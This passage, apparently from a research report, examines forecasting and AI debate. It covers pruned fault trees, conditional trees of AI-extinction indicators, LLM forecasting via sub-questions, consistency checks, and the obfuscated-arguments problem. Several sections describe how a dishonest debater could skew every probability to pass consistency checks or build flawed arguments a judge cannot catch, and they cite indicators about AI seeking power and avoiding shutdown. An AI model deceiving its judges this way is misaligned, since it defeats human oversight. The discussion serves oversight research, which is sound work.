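| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
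| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group shown a pruned tree made only 16% of the adjustment it should have made, and the second made 28%. In a follow-up study, people who saw pruned trees also thought starting failures of all kinds were less common.

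Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the adjustment. However, 29 mechanics are too few for a precise comparison. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

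A debate judge given a list of sub-claims is in the same position as the students. Suppose a debater adds up accurate failure rates for the battery, the fuel system and the engine, and the judge assumes that everything else accounts for 14% of failures. If the correct share is 46.8%, the judge's estimate of all failures will be too low by a factor of 1.6. Checking the three listed rates more carefully wouldn't help. Reminding the judge that lists can be incomplete probably wouldn't help much either, because the students had already been warned in their instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover everything.

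An opponent rewarded for naming missing branches could do better. The opponent can quickly ask "What about the ignition?", and any judge who has owned a car can see that it belongs on the list. Ignored routes also weakened the political and AI forecasts, and there too a critic only had to name a plausible one. The car experiment included no such opponent, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The reward would have to depend on how much a branch changes the total risk, or the opponent would pad the list with trivial ones. Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. That threshold would be too high for the car, because restoring all three branches missing from the first pruned tree raises the total by a factor of only 1.6. The opponent should also have to explain how the failure would happen and give some evidence of its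 rate. The reviewers complained that serious criticism of the reactor study was lost among many comments that offered no analysis or evidence of error.

An opponent can name only the branches it thinks of, however well it is rewarded. In the three years after the study came out, nobody showed that a missing accident sequence would double or triple its estimate. Some reviewers took this as a sign that any omissions were fairly small, but others still worried that such a sequence would turn up. One member of the review group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown accident paths in such a complex machine and be confident that the total probability was far below the limit that the operating record could establish.

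## Near-term indicators for long-run AI risk

Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves had failed. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI, so nobody can forecast that risk in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, looked for indicators of the risk, which are events that either will or won't happen by a set date well before 2100. It asked forecasters how much each indicator would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

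Once an indicator has settled, a debate judge can check it like any other present fact. The judge then needs to know how much the result changes the forecast for 2100, which the institute's two main studies tried to measure.

### Building a conditional tree

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and its risks, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the world's population to below 5,000. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would make them much more worried. They chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. Most then repeated the exercise for later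 dates, such as 2050 and 2070, moving along a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

One interview produces a single path through the tree. A full conditional tree also has branches for the cases where an indicator doesn't happen. Seven superforecasters later filled in a tree with four indicators, which has 16 possible combinations of "yes" and "no". They gave the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred.

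The superforecasters initially estimated the risk at 0.94% on average. Their estimate would fall to about a third of that if none of the four warning signs in the tree appeared, and rise by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%, if all four did. Even that higher estimate would be below the experts' initial average of 16.8%.

A conditional tree avoids one weakness of the chains behind the Trump and AGI forecasts, because leaving out an indicator doesn't automatically lower the forecast. Extinction doesn't require any of the indicators, and the forecast is an average over all the branches. But every branch ends in an overall judgement about extinction, which is as hard to check as the original forecast.

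### Scoring one indicator

A good indicator needs a reasonable chance of going either way, and its answer must matter. Suppose a forecaster's current probability of extinction is *p*, the chance of a "yes" on the indicator is *c*, and the forecast would become *a* after a "yes" and *b* after a "no". To be consistent, the forecaster must satisfy

p = c × a + (1 − c) × b

So a forecaster can't expect the answer to move the forecast in a particular direction, but can expect it to move. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of that movement with a logarithmic score. For a new forecast *q*, the distance from the old one is

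D(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of the indicator is the expected distance, c × D(a) + (1 − c) × D(b). They divide this by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen:

maximum = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

One of the highest-scoring indicators was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of some important part of life. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and said that it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For consistency, a "no" must lower the risk to about 0.05%. The score is then

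- from a "yes": 0.005 × 0.367 = 0.00183
- from a "no": 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00015
- total: 0.00198, out of a maximum of 0.00791, or 25%

This forecaster therefore expected the answer to remove a quarter of their uncertainty about extinction. But 92% of the score comes from the one-in-200 chance that the answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", the forecast falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, so a judge who confirmed it would learn very little.

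### The best indicators

The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged each in about a minute, and their answers helped the researchers choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered a few questions each. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum for some of the most informative questions. The last row is the best-scoring of ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

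| Indicator | Settles by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or other parts of life | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
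| Specialists think a pathogen that could cause extinction will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.3% | Not asked |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions settling by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). This isn't surprising, because people who write questions for forecasting platforms aren't usually looking for clues about extinction. The scores are also low, with the average near-term interview question worth about 1.2% of the maximum.

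A few people had a large effect on these averages. The forecaster in the worked example scored the lockout question at 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the average for near-term interview questions would fall to about 0.8%, which is still several times the 0.1% average for the platform questions. The same forecaster's earlier one-minute answers to the lockout question gave a score of only 1.8%.

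Other scores also changed with more thought. For the near-term interview questions, the correlation between people's quick and careful scores was only 0.03. Every superforecaster's quick answers gave the revenue question a score of zero, but it came second among the near-term questions in the longer survey, so a debater could cite either result.

The experts found later indicators much more useful. Their questions settling between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those settling by 2030. Their best indicator was whether an AI system that is both generally capable and aligned exists by 2070. If no such system existed by then, the experts would be more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken its absence to mean that nobody had built general AI.

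### Two months of argument

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers paid participants to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so short-term expectations didn't explain most of the gap.

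Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent long enough on the arguments about AI, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

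Two groups, one sceptical of AI risk and one concerned about it, forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

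The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The question that most reduced disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

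Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" about METR | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk of catastrophe after a "no" | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

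The researchers combined the two chances of a "yes" into one of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

The answer should therefore close the gap by about one point. The researchers calculate a reduction of 5.35% on their logarithmic measure, which they convert to 1.2 points.

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The question is expected to bring them closer because a "no" would reassure Yael. Other pairs reacted differently, but some version of this question was the best crux that would resolve by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

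The low starting forecasts limited how much any indicator could be expected to change them. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of.

### The disagreements that remained

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting AI to use.

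They also disagreed about whether advanced AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the groups' estimates were much closer, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

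One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, thought the groups were breaking the problem down in opposite ways. The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, which gave a low risk. The concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the things that had to go right for humanity to survive, which gave a high risk. With five steps at 70% each, the first method gives a 17% chance of extinction and the second gives 83%.

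Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group would learn most from five named alignment researchers becoming less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers changing their minds. A judge who cited those researchers to settle a debate would first have to decide whose opinions count as evidence.

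### Where the indicators stand in late 2026

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions settle in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Usually only a "yes" can come earlier. The METR question could settle as "yes" at any time if a suitable group reached all three conclusions, but reports of an AI agent misbehaving wouldn't be enough. It can't settle as "no", the answer that would reassure Yael, until the end of 2030.

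Time without a "yes" provides a little evidence. Suppose Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes" was spread evenly from mid-2023 to the end of 2030, and METR had still not reached those conclusions by December 2026. The chance of a "yes" by the end of 2030 would then be about 20%. After checking more than three years of evidence, the judge would lower Yael's forecast of catastrophe only from 22.9% to about 21.6%.

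One of the interview questions, due in 2026, required at least two of three things to happen: AI systems alone write three review articles for reasonably prominent journals, AI systems alone write three apps in commercial use, and over 70% of a group of leading mechanical engineers say they couldn't do their research without AI. A judge could look for the articles and apps but would have to decide what "alone" means. Somebody would have to survey the engineers.

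The deadline for the OpenAI question is June 2027. The company disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in May 2024, which makes a "no" more likely. But since the superforecasters scored the question at only 0.3% of the maximum, even a definite answer should barely affect their forecasts.

Progress in some areas where AI has advanced quickly would also do little to settle the disagreement. In 2023, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI met the project's test for solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and at about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic gave 0.12% and 0.10%. So if a judge found that AI had passed the test, the two sides would remain almost as far apart as before.

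Nobody has yet properly tested whether people change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. Early evidence is mixed. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the 2023 project, and three of them cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers or the public. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet the median concerned participant had said that a US rule requiring AI systems to be tested before release wouldn't change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues thought these answers seemed inconsistent, although general attention to AI risk is different from one particular rule.

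Two of the seven superforecasters who filled in the full tree raised their forecasts between July 2023 and the first half of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have reacted to events, or the exercise may have changed their minds.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute's 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions that had settled and the long-run risk they had forecast. If the most accurate short-term forecasters had also agreed about 2100, a judge could have given their view more weight.

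One of the questions was when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters predicted 2035 and the experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, though the experts were closer. An early medal doesn't show whether AI will want to harm people or whether society could stop it.

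No clear relationship has appeared after three years, though one could still emerge over a longer period. For now, a debater's record on questions like these gives the judge little reason to prefer that debater's forecast for 2100.

### When both debaters accept the fact

The researchers also asked how a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070 would affect the likelihood of catastrophe. A judge could check for such growth in national accounts. Ten of the 22 participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Two debaters could therefore agree that the growth had happened and draw opposite conclusions from it.

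Warning shots cause the same difficulty. One question asked whether AI would kill large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe if the answer was "yes" was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a later version, it was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Individual answers to the later version ranged from 6% to 90%.

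A reader asked why the experts in the other study thought the lockout indicator would increase the risk, when such an event might prompt governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was very small, and that the experts might expect a weaker response to people losing access to services than to people dying. This is a reasonable explanation, but it adds a conditional step about how governments would react, which the debaters could also dispute.

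The judge can still check whether a debater's numbers are consistent. If a debater puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the chance of an indicator at 40%, the risk after a "yes" can't be above 2.5%, because 0.4 × 2.5% is 1%. Forecasters in both studies exceeded this limit, so the check is worth doing. But a risk of 0.5% after a "yes" would also pass.

Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has invited the public to forecast four of the indicators and the risk of extinction, both overall and given each indicator's answer. A judge could check a debater's probability of a "yes" on an indicator against the public's forecast, and eventually compare both with the outcome. Nobody can score the forecasts that link an indicator to extinction until the extinction question resolves, and it can't resolve as "no" before 2100.

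## Language models that forecast through sub-questions

Experts took months to write and score a few dozen indicators of AI risk. A language model can write sub-questions for hundreds of forecasts in far less time, and researchers can test whether those sub-questions improve forecasts on questions that resolve within weeks.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

AI systems have quickly come close to matching strong human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's team of top bots scored 20 points per question worse than its team of professionals, on a scale where zero means a tie. Wilson puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. Professionals still took the top four places on the summer's individual leaderboard. The near-tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

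Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots then held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about future events. These systems are mostly specialised, but Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

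None of these results covers a forecast ten or thirty years ahead.

### Five hundred forecasts with and without sub-questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a direct test by researchers at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. In October 2025 they drew 500 questions at random from a pool of 1,499, all due to settle by the end of that year. One question in the pool was whether at least eight new F-16 fighters would arrive in Bulgaria by then.

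For each main question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions meant to be informative about it. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read the sub-questions, GPT-5's research and forecasts for them, and GPT-5's research on the main question, and gave a final probability. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also made forecasts using only the research on the main question.

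The sub-questions improved the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers checked how much this depended on the particular questions by randomly redrawing the sample 10,000 times, allowing repeats. The forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the draws. The paper calls the improvement significant, although 94.4% is just short of the usual 95% standard, even for a one-sided test.

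The researchers also split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. If only 40% of the events given a 60% chance happen, the forecaster is badly calibrated. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that didn't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer was "yes", so it is the same for both sets of forecasts.

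| | Without sub-questions | With sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |

The whole gain came from better calibration. With sub-questions, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. On the full set of 1,499 questions, about 29% of the answers were "yes", while the models' average forecasts lay between 37% and 42%. If the same lean towards "yes" explains most of the calibration error in the sample, lowering every forecast might have achieved much of the gain without sub-questions.

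Extra research may explain some of it too. The agents searched more when they had sub-questions to answer, and did so two days later, on 23 October instead of 21 October. Two days of news rarely matters much to a question with ten weeks left, but it can settle a few questions. A fairer comparison would have given the other forecasts the same amount of extra research about the main question, done on the same day.

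The experiment also had no rule for combining the sub-forecasts, so Gemini 3 Pro could weigh them in any way or ignore them. A judge could check the research behind each sub-question but not the step from the sub-forecasts to the final probability.

### Splitting by instruction alone

The evidence on prompting is less encouraging. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, testing each on four models from 2024 with 100 ForecastBench questions that settled in December 2024. The table shows the estimated change in Brier score for the most relevant prompts. Negative values mean better forecasts.

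| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| How often the event would happen in similar cases | −0.014 |
| A base rate first, then adjustments | −0.011 |
| A simulated debate | −0.003 |
| Breaking the event into parts | +0.007 |
| A Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Of these six, only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was statistically significant in the main analysis. Bayesian reasoning means starting from a probability and revising it in proportion to the strength of each piece of evidence. Forecasts made with that prompt were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. But asking a model to reason step by step produced forecasts 17 points away without making them less accurate, so more extreme forecasts alone probably don't explain the harm.

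The two prompts about past frequencies helped significantly in a simpler analysis that didn't account for the same questions and models appearing many times. When Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two prompts in a second study, which added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, the improvement shrank to 0.004 and could easily have been due to chance.

The second study also included a prompt that superforecasters wrote. It told the model to think of two or three statements that would change its forecast if true, give new odds for each case, and settle on a final answer. The prompt made the Brier score worse by 0.023, a statistically significant difference. Of all the prompts, this one is the closest to asking a debater for its cruxes.

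The simulated debate tells us little about AI debate, because a single model answered the prompt and faced no opponent trying to win.

These results are compatible with those of the FutureSearch experiment because the prompts gave the models no new information. The models couldn't search the web, and their training data ended in July 2024 or earlier. One question was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, and splitting that question can't produce a weather forecast. In the FutureSearch experiment, by contrast, an agent looked something up for each sub-question. Similarly, in the human experiments, splitting helped when people knew the parts better than the whole.

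The two studies also used models a generation apart, and neither study is precise. The Fermi prompt's result has a standard error of about 0.005, so it is compatible with anything from a gain of 0.002 to a harm of 0.018. The studies suggest that sub-questions are useful mainly for planning research. A judge should credit a debater for the facts that sub-questions turn up, but give little credit for splitting the question.

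### Asking a model what its forecast depends on

A debate rule might require each side to name its decisive sub-claims at the start. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had a model forecast the same event many times and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They call these questions the model's cruxes. If every forecast agrees that an airline is short of cash, its cash position isn't a crux in this sense, however important it is.

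The main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, forecast each game nine times, each time from a different pair of scouting reports. The model then compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which they differed. Separately, it read all the scouting reports but none of the forecasts, and predicted what those questions would be.

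The researchers pooled up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped the paraphrases, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. On average, 13.4% of the groups did. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a predicted crux might be marked as an actual one, the average was 39.2%. The real figure was below the shuffled one in 55 of the 59 games.

A score below the shuffle shows that the two lists are about different things, not that random guesses would have found the cruxes more often. Suppose each list has supplied 25 cruxes, and one group contains four paraphrases of the same crux. If the labels were random, the group would contain cruxes from both lists 89% of the time. If the model made the same wrong prediction in four different wordings, the group contains cruxes from only one.

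The result was similar for 15 questions from Metaculus, with 39.9% of groups shared against 70.9% after shuffling. That comparison is less fair because the forecasts drew on web searches, while the model predicting the cruxes was given only the question text. In the basketball test, it had every report that the forecasts used. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the basketball gap by about a third, and three open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. But the basketball forecasts came from fairly small models, and the test counted every crux equally, so some missed cruxes may have mattered little.

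Before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ on whether free throws would be decisive. One actual difference was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March. A judge could look up the second claim before the game but couldn't check the first until it was over. The contrast is partly explained by the researchers' having asked for verifiable facts when comparing forecasts. Still, the comparison produced a good leaf claim that the model hadn't predicted.

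So debaters should give complete forecasts first and then look for the sub-claim that contributes most to their disagreement. In the fusion debate, the optimist's forecast was almost nine times the sceptic's, and the grid step contributed a factor of 4.7. Anyone could find that step by dividing the optimist's probability for each step by the sceptic's. If the rules had required the debaters to choose a sub-claim beforehand, they might well have chosen net energy, the most famous obstacle to fusion, on which they differed by a factor of only 1.2.

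If a debater hasn't written its forecast as a chain, the judge could ask it for several independent forecasts and compare them. In the basketball test, the cruxes taken from a single forecast came much closer to the shuffled figure than the predictions did, but one forecast still missed many cruxes. Five forecasts revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes that nine did, and the count was still rising at nine. A debater could also learn to hide a weak point by giving the same answer every time.

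### Sub-questions that move a market

Another test of a sub-question is whether its answer changes informed opinion. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, a model had to write a yes-or-no sub-question that would settle within a set 30-day period. The researchers then compared the Polymarket question's average price in the day before the sub-question settled with its average in the day after. They scored the change in bits, using the same kind of logarithmic distance that McCaslin and colleagues used for AI risk.

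The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. A randomly chosen moment in the same period scored 0.007 (a move to about 55%), and the best possible moment, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.129 (about 71%). No forecaster could reach the hindsight figure, because some large moves come from surprises. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested eight.

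Small differences in the wording of a sub-question can matter a great deal. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's sub-question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two men, and by 0.002 bits when formal charges followed four days later. A debater could exploit this by proposing a claim that sounds decisive but that everyone already expects to be true.

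Good sub-questions help once their answers are known. When the researchers told three other models how Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions had turned out, those models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. That is more than twice the gain in the FutureSearch experiment, though the questions were different. But those answers only became known after the forecast date, so a judge who must rule today would have to wait for them. The indicators that experts chose for AI risk have the same problem.

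### Three probabilities that don't multiply

A judge can test whether a debater's probabilities are consistent with one another before any outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions separately and compared the answers. One check was whether the answers obeyed the product rule.

In a constructed example, a model gives an 80% chance that parliament will fund the rail line and a 45% chance that the line will open by 2040 if parliament funds it. When the model is prompted separately for the chance that both will happen, its estimate is 50%. But 0.80 × 0.45 is 0.36, so at least one of the three estimates must be wrong.

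If the model had to trade at these prices, an opponent could make money whatever happened. The opponent sells the model a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if both events happen. It then buys two tickets from the model. The first costs 45p and pays £1 if the line opens, with a refund if parliament refuses the money. The second costs 36p and pays 45p if parliament approves the money. The opponent ends up 14p ahead in every case, which is the gap between 0.50 and 0.36.

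Paleka and colleagues turn this idea into a score. If *m* is the product of the first two probabilities and *j* is the stated probability of both events, the violation is

−2 × ln(√(m × j) + √((1 − m) × (1 − j)))

With *m* = 0.36 and *j* = 0.50, this comes to 0.020. They count 0.01 or more as a failure, because models vary a little from one answer to the next. The rail forecaster would have passed with a joint probability of 45%, even though that is nine points too high.

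By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the multiplication check on 41% of the sets built from forecasting-platform questions and 66% of those built from news stories. GPT-4o also failed 66% of the time on questions that won't settle until 2028. Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search about an event and its opposite separately. The two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%, although De Neufville writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities must total 100%.

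Inconsistency predicts fairly well which forecasters will be inaccurate. Across about a dozen combinations of model and prompt, violations of the multiplication rule had a correlation of 0.92 with later Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms, and 0.71 on questions from news stories. Error rates on a test of general knowledge had weaker correlations, at 0.55 and 0.38. Other consistency checks were unreliable. For example, checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100% gave a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

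These correlations compare whole forecasters, so a judge can't use them to tell whether a particular forecast is wrong. Paleka and colleagues also note that they tested only a few models, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the pattern. All the questions with known outcomes settled within months. Still, a judge could run hundreds of consistency checks on a debater today, including on questions about 2040, and treat a poor result as a reason for doubt.

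### Consistent forecasts that are still wrong

A debater can deliberately skew the probability at every step of a chain and still pass the multiplication check by reporting the product as the forecast. The check tests only whether the numbers are consistent with one another.

Removing a contradiction between forecasts doesn't necessarily remove the mistake behind it. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Both can't be right, because every win by five is also a win by one. Setting both to 45% makes them consistent. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the change makes it worse.

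Their experiments with the GPT-5.1 forecaster gave similarly mixed results. When a language model without special training reconciled the forecasts, they became fully consistent but their Brier score got 4% worse. Moving the numbers by the smallest amount that made them consistent improved the score by about 3%. The best method was to train a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before adjusting them. This improved the Brier score by 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by less than 3%.

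A debate judge could use contradictions in the same way, as a sign of where to look. If the rail forecaster says 80%, 45% and 50%, the judge can't tell from the arithmetic alone which number to change, so the opponent should ask for the reasons behind each one. If the 50% came from a list of comparable lines and the 45% was a guess, the judge should raise the 45%.

Consistency checks may also lose their value once debaters train to pass them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several checks, though not the multiplication one. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the checks a model is most likely to fail, a role that suits the opponent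 in a debate. This approach would catch a debater who skewed some answers and forgot to adjust the others to match, but not one who calculated every answer from the same skewed steps.

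## Debates in which neither side could find the error

If a debater skews the probability of every step in a forecast and then multiplies the probabilities correctly, the opponent has to find what is wrong with the steps. In experiments at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, human debaters sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

### Physics puzzles with an expert on each side

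Barnes and colleagues took their debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the physics defended different answers, only one of which was correct. The goal was for a judge who knew much less to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In the early free-form debates, they found that even very smart judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably pick the right answer.

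Narrowing each round to one disputed claim made it harder to dodge questions, but debaters could still exploit vague words. A debater might use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one round, then the ice and the air inside it in the next. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved from the earlier round. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. Human debaters can't be copied, so they imitated this by going back and replaying the round.

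Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the error in it.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that debate had a general weakness, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, every physics question they had studied allowed a long argument for the wrong answer, with a flaw that neither debater could find.

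In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the error. Barnes and Christiano give an example where he couldn't. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had found when they wrote. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them is much harder. If a debater claims that there are no factors in one part of the possible range and none in the rest, the opponent knows that at least one claim is false but not which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that the test is easy to check and the factors are hard to find. Honest debaters had no similar explanation to give for the physics arguments.

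A judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

There is little evidence on how common this is. In 2021, Barnes told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that her team had written several such arguments and judged them by eye, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. The team also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Li and colleagues still designed debate protocols in response to the problem.

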